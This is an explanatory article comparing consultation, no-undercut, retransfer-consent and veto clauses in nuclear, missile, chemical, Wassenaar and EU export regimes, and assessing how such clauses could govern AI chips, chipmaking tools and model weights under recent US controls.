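# Consultation and veto clauses in export regimes for AI chips and model weights

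## What is a consultation or veto clause?

Governments that supply sensitive goods often form export regimes, in which they agree on what to control and on what terms to export it. A consultation clause lets one member ask for talks about a sale that another member plans to allow. A veto clause lets a member stop the sale by objecting. Both clauses apply to third-party deals, which are sales to which the government asking for talks or objecting is not a party.

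Four multilateral export regimes operate today, according to a June 2026 account by SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. The Nuclear Suppliers Group dates from 1975, the Australia Group (for chemical and biological weapons) from 1985, the Missile Technology Control Regime from 1987 and the Wassenaar Arrangement from 1996. Wassenaar covers conventional arms and dual-use items, which are civilian goods with military uses. It succeeded the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), through which the Western bloc restricted exports to the Communist bloc during the Cold War. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that CoCom's controls covered semiconductors.

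No group of suppliers has yet put a consultation or veto clause for AI into practice. Most of the evidence on how these clauses work comes from nuclear, missile, dual-use and arms exports, and it applies only partly to AI.

### What the suppliers sell

AI chips are processors that data centres use by the thousand to train and run AI models. "AI compute" means these chips and the data centres that house them. Few companies design the chips. *AI Chip Sales*, the research group Epoch AI's running estimate of shipments, covers five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) that account for the large majority of the world's capacity.

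Making the chips also depends on suppliers in other countries. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits, and its customers include Taiwan's TSMC, according to Reuters' *ASML Keeps Lock on EUV Lithography for AI Chip Boom* (2026). South Korea's SK Hynix, a key supplier of the fast memory that AI data centres need, plans to buy around $8 billion of ASML's machines by the end of 2027, according to Garg's *SK Hynix invests in EUV as AI boom tightens conventional DRAM supply* (2026). A Dutch or Korean refusal could therefore hold up a chip that an American company designed, so a clause for AI would have to consider chipmaking tools as well as chips.

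Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy and enough compute can run the model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) notes that hardware is tangible, so a seller can count and withhold it, while trained models are easy to share and one person's copy takes nothing away from another's.

### Who decides, and why other suppliers care

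An export licence is a government's permission for a company to make a particular sale or kind of sale abroad. The exporter checks whether the product is on its government's control list and whether the destination or buyer triggers a licence requirement. If a licence is needed, the exporter applies to the licensing authority. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security handles licences for chips and other dual-use goods. The Bureau weighs the intended user, destination and use when deciding on an application, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS.

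Other governments have no role in this process. According to SIPRI, states are obliged to regulate trade in military and dual-use items but also have a right to decide what their own controls contain. A consultation or veto clause is an exception to that right, and a government accepts one only in return for something, usually the same power over its neighbours' controls.

Suppliers want such a hold because a buyer they refuse may get the goods from someone else, in which case the refusal loses them a sale and protects nobody. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, said in December 2024 that she had to make sure China "can't just buy this stuff from Japan or Korea or the Europeans". A supplier may also fear that the recipient will misuse the goods or pass them on to somebody worse.

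### The powers, from weakest to strongest

Suppose that country A is about to license the sale of 50,000 AI chips to a company in country D. Country B, also a supplier, objects because it suspects that the chips will end up with D's army. The order is large for one buyer, though small compared with the holdings of the big cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's stock at the equivalent of around 5 million Nvidia H100s, the usual unit for such comparisons. Without a consultation or veto clause, B can raise its objection with A, but A can approve the sale anyway.

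**Notification** obliges A to tell the other members about the sale. B has a chance to lobby if A gives notice before granting the licence, but can do little more than protest and watch D more closely if the notice comes afterwards. A regime may require only denial notifications, which report the licences that a member refused. B would then hear nothing from A about the 50,000 chips, since A means to approve the sale.

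**Consultation on request** lets B request talks, which A must then hold. B can share intelligence about the buyer or suggest conditions such as smaller shipments and inspections. A still makes the decision and, unless the clause forbids it, may start shipping before the talks end.

**Consultation with a standstill** closes that gap because A may not go ahead until the talks end. A time limit, such as 30 days, caps how long B can delay A. Without one, B can prolong the talks until D gives up and buys elsewhere, which turns its right to talk into a veto in practice. Under tacit consent, B's silence at the deadline counts as agreement, so B can't hold A up by failing to reply, whether deliberately or because its ministries are slow.

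**A no-undercut rule** applies after an earlier refusal. If B turned down a similar order from D last spring and notified the others, A must consult B before approving this one, though A may normally still approve it afterwards. B can invoke the rule only if it gave up a sale of its own. This discourages frivolous objections, but it also means B cannot invoke the rule if D never applied to B. The rule's place in the ranking is debatable. It can bind A less than a long standstill does, but A has to approach B and explain why it is taking business that B declined.

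**Retransfer consent** gives the original supplier a true power to refuse, over a narrower set of goods. If A's company wants to resell the 50,000 chips to D, B can refuse if the company bought them from B, but not if A's own industry made them. US law works this way without any regime. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, US regulations cover US-origin goods wherever they are, and treat a shipment from one foreign country to another as a "reexport" that may need a US licence.

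The weak point of retransfer consent is that it depends on B finding out about the retransfer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes that chip controls rely on the ability to check end use after the sale and detect diversion through third countries, but do not themselves provide it. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia for 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. This evidence is circumstantial, but a gap that large would be unexpected if retransfer consent were effective.

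**A veto over each transfer** lets B stop the sale regardless of who made the chips or whether B has ever refused D. A no longer has the final decision on its own industry's exports. A regime can also give that decision to a central body instead of B. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that members sell AI chips only with authorisation and tracking by such a body, with a presumption of approval for sales among members. Even a veto, the strongest form of clause, remains a promise between states. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) finds it difficult to make shared chip controls of this sort robust against a country that later decides to break them. If A ships over B's veto, B can complain, retaliate or leave the regime.

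### Vetoing a sale and vetoing a rule

Newspapers and officials also use "veto" in a different sense, to mean a member's power to block changes to the control lists of the four existing regimes, which work by consensus. SIPRI reports that Russia, which belongs to three of them, has used its position to block new entries. According to CSIS, the Wassenaar list can typically be amended only once a year, and adding an item can take up to three years even when nobody is obstructing.

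That is a veto over rules, and its effect is nearly the opposite of a veto over transfers. A member that blocks a new list entry keeps the item off the common list, so no one has a reason under the regime to refuse a sale, whereas blocking a transfer keeps the goods at home. In the example, B could not block the transfer of the 50,000 chips if it held only a veto over rules. A could use the same veto to its own advantage by keeping AI chips off the list entirely.

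A government can also impose its own controls when a multilateral rule is blocked. The Wassenaar Arrangement has failed to adopt several major proposals since 2022, but SIPRI notes that the group's discussions of quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) contributed to national and EU controls. In June 2023, the Netherlands used its own powers to introduce a licence requirement for exporting chipmaking equipment.

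The two kinds of veto coincide in one situation, when the standing rule is a ban and members must agree unanimously on every exception. Any member can then block a sale by blocking its exception. The effect of a consensus requirement in a regime's founding text therefore depends on what the members are deciding and what happens if they fail to agree.

### Blocking a foreign sale without asking anyone

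The United States can stop some third-party deals without a consultation or veto clause and without talks. Its foreign direct product rule extends US licensing to certain goods that foreign companies make abroad with US technology. A product falls under US regulations if it was made with specified US technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment came from such technology, and if it is going to a covered place or buyer and, in most versions of the rule, is of a listed type. The seller must then work out separately whether the sale needs a licence. The version for advanced AI chips in Bureau of Industry and Security regulations covers destinations worldwide.

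If B is the United States, A's company may need a licence from Washington even after A's government has approved the sale to D. This can happen even though A's factory has never shipped anything through an American port, because the factory runs on equipment derived from US technology. If the company needs a licence and ships without one, it faces US penalties.

*Out of Control*, a 2026 law journal comment on the rule, traces it to 1959 and dates its major expansion to 2020, when the first Trump administration aimed it at the Chinese company Huawei. The comment's best example is Seagate, a disk-drive maker legally based in Ireland. Seagate lawfully sent machines to its factories in Singapore, used them to coat hard disks, and sold the disks to Huawei. Disks of that kind faced no special control, but the machines were products of controlled US technology, so the sale broke US rules. *Out of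 Control* argues that versions of the rule that cover any product sold to a buyer on a US blacklist strain international law. It objects much less to versions that name particular sensitive items, as the AI chip version does.

Unlike a consultation clause, the rule gives A no hearing and no matching right over B's exports. CSIS finds that no US ally has a meaningful equivalent, though China has recently acquired powers that reach abroad. The rule works only to the extent that sellers and buyers fear American enforcement. In 2025 US officials warned that using Huawei's Ascend 910C chip anywhere could violate US export rules. By September 2026 Malaysia was leaning towards that chip for a state AI project worth $494 million, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning*.

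### How AI differs from the older cases

A handful of governments could cover nearly all leading AI chips, whereas the older regimes have dozens of members. That makes a clause easier to negotiate and gives each objection more effect, because a buyer refused by the members has few other suppliers. Huawei is the obvious alternative, but the company said in September 2026 that it could not meet demand even in China and had no plan for full expansion abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

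AI chips also age quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, quarterly sales rise by roughly a quarter during a three-month standstill, so the 50,000 chips that D receives are a smaller share of what its rivals are buying, and perhaps a generation old. The same delay would barely matter to the buyer of a nuclear reactor, which takes years to build, but it can greatly reduce the value of a chip order. The right to delay an export, even without a right to block it, is therefore probably worth more in AI than experience with reactors suggests.

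Cloud access also weakens a clause that counts only shipments. D's company can rent chips in a foreign data centre without anything crossing D's border, so B could veto the shipment of the 50,000 chips and D could still rent as many. Epoch AI estimates that five US companies own over 70% of the world's AI compute, and all but one of them rent part of it out. In January 2026 the US House of Representatives passed a bill to let the Bureau of Industry and Security regulate remote access directly. Gibson Dunn's *Trump Administration New Tariffs on and Export Licensing Requirements for Advanced Semiconductors* contrasts the bill with the limited steps the Bureau had taken until then.

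Model weights are the hardest case. If A's first delivery of chips is diverted, B might hope to stop the next one, but someone who has a model's weights can copy them without another delivery and pass them on without leaving a customs record. Once a developer publishes the weights, there is no buyer to refuse, and US regulations generally exempt published software and information. B would have to object before the first release. The closest older parallel is the control of nuclear know-how, such as blueprints, though using a blueprint still requires a factory.

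## What do the clauses in existing export regimes say?

Among the main consultation clauses in force, only the European Union's are law. In its account of itself, published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) says its guidelines are not legally binding, although its 48 members commit to applying them through national legislation. It also says it takes no collective decisions on licence applications. The Missile Technology Control Regime, or MTCR (2017), calls itself an informal and voluntary association of 35 countries, and SIPRI (2025) describes the Australia Group as informal too. No court enforces these commitments, so their strength depends largely on whether the text says members "will" do something, "should" do it or only "should consider" it.

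### Nuclear exports

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) has two sets of guidelines. Part 1, *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023), covers items made specially for nuclear use, such as reactors and enrichment plants. These items form the "trigger list", so called because exporting them triggers a requirement for IAEA safeguards, the inspections and accounting that check for diversion to weapons. Part 2 covers dual-use goods.

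Paragraph 17(b) of Part 1 is the general consultation clause. Suppliers should consult other governments on "specific sensitive cases", "as each deems appropriate", so that no transfer adds to the risk of conflict or instability. In the earlier example, where B objects to A's sale of 50,000 AI chips to a company in D, A would judge for itself whether the case was sensitive and which governments to consult. B, also a supplier, could ask for talks, but it would have no right to consultation on request, and A would have no duty to delay the shipment.

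The exporter has less freedom over enrichment and reprocessing, the two technologies that can yield material for bombs. Under paragraph 6(d), suppliers are to consult the other members before they start deliveries of either. The consultation covers only the "non-proliferation-related terms and conditions" of the transfer, so the exporter does not have to ask whether it should make the sale at all. The exporter may also wait to consult until it has signed a contract that would be costly to abandon.

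The guidelines mainly use fixed conditions to determine whether a supplier should sell. Under paragraph 6(a), suppliers should not authorise enrichment or reprocessing transfers unless the recipient meets six criteria, including full compliance with the Non-Proliferation Treaty and an agreement with the supplier on peaceful use and retransfer. An objector who can point to an unmet criterion has a much better case than one who only distrusts the buyer.

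Paragraph 4(b) covers exceptional supplies to non-nuclear-weapon states that lack safeguards on all their nuclear material. A supplier should allow these only when they are essential for the safe operation of existing facilities, and should inform the other members and, "if appropriate", consult them. Unusually, the supplier should do this whether it intends to approve the transfer or refuse it. When the group agreed in 2008 to permit civil nuclear trade with India, it added separate duties for members to report the transfers they approve and consult regularly on how the policy is working. Members can also call a meeting if they think one is necessary.

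#### When a recipient may have broken the rules

Paragraph 17(c) instead applies when at least one supplier believes that a recipient has violated its understandings with a supplier, particularly by exploding a nuclear device or by breaching or illegally ending IAEA safeguards. The suppliers should then consult promptly through diplomatic channels to find out what happened.

During consultations, suppliers "will not act in a manner that could prejudice" measures that others may take over their dealings with that recipient. This is firmer than most of the document, but under the next sentence each supplier should only "consider suspending" its trigger-list transfers. The text therefore doesn't settle whether a supplier may go on delivering parts under an old contract. The supplier could claim that routine deliveries prejudice nobody, and another member could reply that a joint embargo means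 little if the goods have already arrived. 17(c) also doesn't help a government that simply dislikes a pending sale, since B could use it against A's chip deal only if it believed that D had already broken a commitment.

The group sets firmer timing for cases that the IAEA has examined. If the agency reports a serious breach of safeguards, suppliers should consider suspending trigger-list transfers while it investigates. If the agency's Board of Governors finds non-compliance, requires corrective steps or decides that it can't verify that no diversion has occurred, paragraph 17(e) calls for an extraordinary plenary within one month. Suppliers use the meeting to compare national policies and decide on a response. They "support" suspension in such cases, but the authority to suspend transfers stays with national governments or the UN Security Council.

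When an outside body's finding starts the time limit, it spares members from having to accuse another member's customer. This part of the nuclear model doesn't transfer well to AI, which has no counterpart to the IAEA's board. Someone would have to build an inspectorate before a clause could rely on its findings.

#### Consent to retransfer, and to new rules

Paragraph 9(b) is the closest the guidelines come to a veto over a transfer. A recipient needs the original supplier's consent to pass on heavy water, weapons-usable material, or enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water plants and their technology. For other trigger-list items, it needs consent when it does not itself require full safeguards as a condition of supply. The original supplier secures this right before any resale through assurances between governments.

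The right also covers plants and equipment of the same type that the recipient derived from the supplier's originals. The consent provision for dual-use goods in an older edition of the *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* likewise extends to "any replica". Nuclear suppliers had to consider copying because a buyer can learn from one centrifuge how to build another, and the same problem is more acute for model weights.

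Paragraph 18 requires unanimous consent for any change to the guidelines, which is a veto over rules and not over sales.

### Once one member has refused

No-undercut rules take effect when a member refuses an export. The NSG adopted its version in Warsaw in 1992, after evidence that a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty had pursued a secret weapons programme using dual-use goods that the guidelines did not cover. According to the IAEA document, members notify each other when they refuse to authorise a dual-use transfer, and they do not approve transfers of such items without first consulting the state that issued the notice. The rule is part of the group's procedures, while the older edition of the Part 2 guidelines contains only a general instruction to exchange information and consult "as necessary and appropriate".

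GAO, the US congressional auditor, found in *Nonproliferation* (2002) that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime all have a formal policy of consulting before one member approves an export that another has refused. The Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) has the fullest public wording. If one member has refused an export, another will license an "essentially identical" one only after consulting the first. Exports are essentially identical if they send the same consignee the same chemical or biological agent, or equipment with the same or similar specifications and performance.

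The definition leaves room for evasion. If B refuses an order from one company in D and a sister company places the same order with A, the consignee has changed and A has no clear duty to consult B. The rule also excludes refusals under national "catch-all" provisions, which let a government stop an unlisted item because of its suspected use. This is a serious gap for a fast-moving technology, because governments are most likely to need catch-all powers before new items are added to the common list.

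Under the Australia Group's rule, a refusal remains in effect until it expires or the refusing government rescinds it. The text sets no fixed number of years for refusals and no deadline for consultation. The refusing government could in theory delay its reply, but the exporting government decides when the consultation has been adequate, since the guidelines leave the transfer to its "sole and sovereign judgment". The exporting government must hear the refusing government's reasons, if it offers any, and may then approve the same sale.

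These clauses depend on members reporting their refusals. According to a WTO publication, a state that wants to join the Australia Group must create a denial notification system. But members can disagree about what they have to report. GAO found that the United States had not told the group about 27 export licences it refused between 1996 and 2002, for destinations that included China, India and Syria. The State Department argued that it had no duty to report them because the licences were refused for reasons other than preventing chemical or biological weapons. But officials of the group's secretariat said that members should report every refusal of an item on the group's list, whatever the reason.

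Informal refusals raise a similar difficulty. The governments of Australia, France and Japan sometimes discouraged companies from applying for licences they expected to refuse, and never reported these cases to the other members. A government that wants its refusals to count against competitors therefore has to refuse licences formally.

In 2002 the three groups with no-undercut policies also did not share their approvals. A member that had refused a sale could learn that another member had approved it only if that member said so or if its own intelligence detected the shipment. One State Department official described the system to GAO as "self-policing". Notices of refusals also travelled at different speeds. The NSG's electronic system distributed them in two days on average, while the missile regime sent paper copies once a month. The chair of one regime told GAO that even a month's delay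 gave a buyer more than enough time to shop around. These figures are more than twenty years old, and the groups may have changed their practice, but the weakness follows from the design, because members cannot act on a refusal until they hear about it.

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) has a retransfer consent rule as well as a no-undercut rule. According to the MTCR, its partners agree to obtain assurances that a recipient will seek their consent before passing on controlled equipment, technology or "any replica thereof". Membership does not entitle partners to buy from one another or oblige them to sell.

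Governments also interpret the missile guidelines for themselves. According to CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, the US State Department announced in September 2025 that it would review exports of certain drones as if they were fighter aircraft, which took them out of the regime's "strong presumption of denial". Amending the guidelines would have required all the partners to agree, but the US could reinterpret them alone. A consultation clause that covers sales but not reinterpretations would not apply to such a change until the first licence application arrived.

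### Notice after the fact

The Wassenaar Arrangement has a weaker rule. Under its *Basic Documents* (2015), the decision to transfer or deny any item is "the sole responsibility of each Participating State", and one member's refusal does not oblige another to refuse. A member that approves a licence must tell the others if one of them refused a licence for an essentially identical transaction in the past three years, preferably within 30 days of the approval and no later than 60. By the time B learned that A had undercut it, the chips might already be in D.

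Even this duty covers only two annexes of the dual-use list, the "sensitive" and "very sensitive" items. Members report each refusal for these items individually, also within 60 days. For the rest of the dual-use list, which made up over 75 per cent of the items in 2002 according to GAO, they report refusals in aggregate twice a year.

Refusal notices also give more detail than reports on approved licences. A refusal notice for a sensitive item names the consignee, the middlemen and the end user, and states the reason. Members report approved licences in aggregate twice a year, giving the item, the quantity and the destination country but not the buyer. B could learn that D had received a certain number of processors and still not know whether they had gone to a university or to the army. GAO found in 2002 that reports on approved exports of some chipmaking equipment lacked the detail to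 show what the machines could do or what the buyer wanted them for, which is directly relevant to an AI clause that covers chipmaking tools.

The Wassenaar Arrangement's notification duties apply only to transfers to non-participating states. Russia is a member, so another member that refuses a Russian buyer has no duty to notify anyone. By contrast, the NSG's Part 1 guidelines apply to transfers to members and non-members alike.

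Members may use normal diplomatic channels to ask each other for more information about a specific transfer. Everything they exchange stays confidential, which protects commercial secrets but also keeps outsiders from checking whether a member has followed the rules.

### A binding objection in the European Union

Article 14(1) of EU regulation 2021/821, which governs exports of dual-use goods, lets one member state block another's export licence. Suppose the 50,000 chips are on the EU's control list and in a Dutch warehouse, and the seller applies for an individual licence in Ireland. The seller must state where the goods are. Ireland must consult the Netherlands immediately, and the Netherlands has 10 working days to object. An objection binds Ireland. If the Dutch authorities don't answer, they count as having no objection. In exceptional cases they can ask for an extension of up to 30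 working days.

The power covers only applications for individual licences, not global licences, which let one exporter supply several buyers or countries. It also doesn't apply to most goods bound for a list of favoured destinations. It depends on where the goods are, so if the chips were in Ireland, the Netherlands could not make a binding objection, even if it had better intelligence about the buyer. That link to territory makes sense in a single market, where a licence from one member is valid across the whole customs territory and goods can leave through another member's ports. Suppliers that share no market or customs border would need some other reason to accept another country's veto. A rule based on location would also be hard to apply to model weights, which can sit on servers in several countries at once.

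Once a member state has consented to an export under Article 14, it must also immediately issue any separate licence the goods need to move between member states, unless circumstances have changed substantially, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

Under Article 14(2), a member state without the goods on its soil can ask the licensing state to refuse a licence, or to suspend, change or revoke one already granted, if the export might prejudice the requesting state's essential security interests. The licensing state must begin non-binding talks at once, and these end within 10 working days. If it approves the export anyway, it has to notify the European Commission and the other members. Article 14(2) does not require it to hold the goods back in the meantime, so they could leave during the talks.

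#### Refusals and shipments on the way out

Article 16 contains the EU's no-undercut rule. Before deciding on an application, a member state must check whether any other member state has a valid refusal for an essentially identical transaction, and consult any that does. The consulted state has 10 working days, which can be extended, to say whether it considers the two transactions essentially identical. It is not asked whether the sale should go ahead. If it doesn't reply in time, it is taken to consider the transactions not essentially identical. If the licensing state then approves the export, it must give the other member states and the Commission the information that explains its decision.

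The regulation is more precise than the Australia Group about how long a refusal lasts. The refusing state must review it within three years and then revoke, amend or renew it. If the state amends or renews the refusal, it remains valid but must be reviewed again every three years. At the third review, the state must explain why it is keeping the refusal.

Finally, Article 21 lets the state through which goods leave the EU hold a shipment that already has a valid licence, if that state suspects that the licensing state overlooked relevant information or that circumstances have changed. It must consult the licensing state without delay. If the licensing state confirms the licence, or fails to reply within 10 working days (30 in exceptional cases), customs must release the goods immediately. As under Articles 14 and 16, the exporter benefits when a state doesn't reply. Of these powers, this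 one comes closest to a true standstill, because it stops goods at the border.

The wording of the EU's Dual-Use Regulation may change. The Commission must evaluate the regulation between September 2026 and September 2028 and has invited comments, according to *EU opens targeted consultation to evaluate Dual-Use Regulation*, published by Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs.

### The clauses compared

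The table shows who can start talks under each clause and who makes the final decision. "Exporter" means the government that licenses the export. Where the standstill is "implied", the exporter must consult before it acts, but no separate sentence forbids it from proceeding.

| Clause | Who starts talks | Trigger | Standstill | Deadline | Who decides | Reasons owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
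| Nuclear Suppliers Group, 17(b) | Any supplier, as it sees fit | A "sensitive" case | No | None | Exporter | No |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group, 6(d) | Exporter must | Enrichment or reprocessing transfer | Implied | Before transfers begin | Exporter | No |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group, 17(c) | Any supplier | Suspected violation by a recipient | Suspension only to be considered | "Promptly" | Suppliers should agree a response | No |
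| Nuclear Suppliers Group, 17(e) | Automatic plenary | Findings by the IAEA's board | Members support suspension; each decides | One month | National governments or the Security Council | No |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group, 9(b) | State passing goods on must ask | Retransfer of specified items | Yes, until consent | None | Original supplier | No |
| No-undercut rules of the NSG (Part 2), Australia Group and missile regime | Exporter must consult the refuser | Earlier refusal of a similar listed item | Implied | None in the Australia Group's text | Exporter | None in the Australia Group's text |
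| Wassenaar Arrangement, II.4 | Nobody; notice only | Approval after another member's refusal in the past three years | No | Notice within 60 days of approval | Exporter | Only for the refusal |
| EU, Article 14(1) | Exporter must | Goods in another member state | Implied | 10 working days, with extension | Any consulted state can block | No |
| EU, Article 14(2) | Any member state | Threat to its essential security interests | No | 10 working days | Exporter | No |
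| EU, Article 16(5) | Exporter must consult the refuser | Valid refusal of an essentially identical transaction | Implied | 10 working days, with extension | Exporter | Yes, if it approves |
| EU, Article 21 | State of exit | Doubts about an existing licence | Yes, at the border | 10 working days, or 30 | Exporter | No |

An EU government that approves a sale after another member's refusal must explain its decision, even though it has only used its ordinary licensing power. A government that blocks another member's licence under Article 14(1) only has to object, without giving reasons. It could do so to protect a competing exporter at home, and the article would not require it to disclose that.

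## Do today's AI export controls give other suppliers a say?

Outside the European Union, whose dual-use rules cover any AI chips on its control list, no AI export control in force gives another supplier a right to consultation. No rule the United States has issued, drafted or debated since January 2025 would have created one either.

Several of these rules involve foreign governments, which can make the rules look more cooperative than they are. In the earlier example, a consultation clause would bring together A, which wants to sell 50,000 AI chips, and B, another supplier that objects. The "government-to-government" terms in American AI rules instead bring together the United States, as supplier, and the government of D, the buyer's country. D makes promises to get the chips, and B takes no part in the negotiation.

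For each arrangement, the table shows who hears of a transfer in advance, which other governments have a role, and who can stop the transfer. BIS is the US Bureau of Industry and Security.

| Arrangement | Status in early December 2026 | Who hears in advance | Other governments with a role | Who can stop a transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion rule (January 2025) | Never enforced, now rescinded | BIS | The buyer's, in talks on higher chip caps | BIS |
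| Pax Silica Declaration (December 2025) | Signed | Nobody | None | Each government, for its own exports |
| Draft chip rule (March 2026) | Withdrawn before issue | BIS | The buyer's, through assurances | BIS |
| Model directive (June 2026) | Eased for "trusted partners" | Commerce Department | None | Commerce Department |
| Data-centre rule (November 2026) | In force | BIS | None | BIS |
| San Francisco Declaration (November 2026) | Signed, working groups planned | Nobody | None | Each government, for its own exports |
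| AI OVERWATCH Act | Before Congress | Committees of Congress, in the House version | None | Commerce Department, or Congress in the House version |

### The diffusion rule

The Biden administration published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, known as the diffusion rule, on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. The law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that the rule sorted countries into three tiers. The 18 US allies in Tier 1, including Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, could buy advanced chips almost freely. Tier 2 countries, most of the rest of the world, faced caps on the number of chips they could buy. Tier 3 countries, those under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia, could not buy them at all.

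A Tier 2 country could get a higher chip cap by negotiating a bilateral understanding with Washington. Tier 1 allies had no part in these talks. Their status gave them easy access to chips but no influence over who else got them.

The rule also contained a form of retransfer consent. Under one exception, a company in a Tier 1 country could receive chips without an individual licence once it had signed a certification. *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI policy documents, gives the wording. The buyer agreed not to pass the chips on to any company based outside the listed countries, or rent them to such a company for training models that the rule controlled, without authorisation from BIS. In the Nuclear Suppliers Group, governments give each other assurances of this kind. Here a company made the promise directly to a US agency, so its own government might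 never have heard that it had asked to resell.

The diffusion rule was also the first US control on closed model weights, meaning weights the developer has not published. It applied to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Nobody could export such weights to Tier 3. Elsewhere, only companies with headquarters in Tier 1 could store them, and only in data centres that met strict security standards. Open-weight models were exempt.

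The control on weights extended to foreign developers through a new version of the foreign direct product rule. Weights trained abroad fell under US regulations, wherever they were going, if the data centre that produced them ran on controlled chips. A developer in an allied country that trained a large enough model on Nvidia chips at home could therefore have needed American permission to send the weights abroad. The same applied to a model it had only fine-tuned, meaning an existing model it had trained further for a particular purpose. The United States would have gained a say over other countries' models without giving those countries a say over American ones.

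Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025. That month BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, "amid protests from industry and U.S. partners and allies", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The allies protested after publication, through ordinary diplomacy. Seven Republican senators had also asked Commerce to withdraw the rule, and the new administration disliked it, so it is hard to tell how much the allies contributed to that decision.

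### The draft rule of March 2026

Commerce promised a replacement, and in March 2026 a draft leaked. It set terms by the size of the order, according to *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. Even an installation of fewer than 1,000 chips could have needed a licence, unless the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer ran software that stopped them from linking into a cluster. A foreign company that wanted up to 100,000 chips would have needed its government to give Washington assurances. Installations of up to 200,000 could have required visits by US export control officials. Above that, Commerce was considering whether to demand security guarantees or investment in American AI data centres.

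The order for 50,000 chips would have fallen in the range that required government assurances. Biden's rule had largely spared close allies, but the draft applied to them too. The government of an allied country that supplies essential parts of the chip industry would have had to give assurances like any other customer.

Saif Khan, a former Biden official at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, thought the draft could help stop chips from reaching China. But he considered the licence requirements too broad, and worried that the administration meant to use them as leverage over allies. The Commerce Department gave some support to that worry when it said it wanted to formalise the approach of its agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both of which had agreed to invest in the United States.

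According to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), the Emirates accepted security conditions in their deal with the United States, including removing Huawei equipment, and committed about $1.4 trillion to US energy and AI projects over a decade. Commerce then authorised exports equivalent to as many as 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to two companies in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Each negotiation was between two governments, so neither the Dutch nor the Korean government could have used it to question the sale.

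A White House official told the news site Axios that the draft did not reflect the president's views on export controls, and by 13 March the administration had withdrawn it without publishing it. Three days later Commerce invited American-led consortia to propose packages of chips, models and software for export. The programme requires the commerce secretary to consult the secretaries of state and energy, among others, when selecting the consortia, but this consultation takes place entirely within the US government.

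### The June 2026 model directive

The draft chip rule did not cover model weights. Three months later, on 12 June 2026, Commerce directed Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to obtain licences before providing its most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

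Officials cited national security. Anthropic said an early version of its strongest model had found serious flaws in all the major operating systems and browsers without human help, and Woodward and Rogoyski write that this kind of capability reportedly triggered the order. The same ability is useful for defence. The Jerusalem Post (2026) reports that, before the order, Anthropic had given selected organisations in more than 15 countries, including health, power and water organisations, access to Mythos to look for weaknesses in their own systems.

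The leaders of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, were due to meet in Evian-les-Bains, France, days later. At the opening dinner on Monday 15 June, representatives of several members raised the idea of a "trusted partners" scheme with Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. The partners could be countries or individual companies. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a 'trusted partners' route to America's top AI models* describes the talks as exploratory, with nothing agreed. Before the end of the month, Commerce authorised release to specific trusted partners, according to a legal update by the law firm Mayer Brown that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. The US granted this exemption from its own order and remained free to decide who qualified.

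Washington probably did not consult any ally before it issued the directive. Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. The allies proposed a workaround three days after the order, which would be odd if they had discussed the terms beforehand. A White House official said afterwards that the president's team had "an open line of communication with our allies", but did not claim that anyone had used it before 12 June. An official may have privately called one or two allied governments, but no rule required such a call, and it did not spare allied users the disruption.

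Most of the consultation clauses in the older regimes would not have helped the allies, because those clauses deal mainly with a supplier that wants to sell and leave it free to refuse. In June the allies were customers who had lost a service. They needed advance notice of a cut-off, or a promise of continued supply. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend "negotiated access guarantees" to countries without their own frontier developers.

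A clause among suppliers also needs more than one supplier, which is a problem for the most advanced models. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, these come from a few firms in the United States and China. A Dutch or Korean government that wanted a say over American models would have to bargain with what its own industry supplies, for instance by offering Washington a say over chipmaking tools or memory. Nobody in the accounts of the Evian talks proposed such an exchange.

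### The rule on overseas data centres

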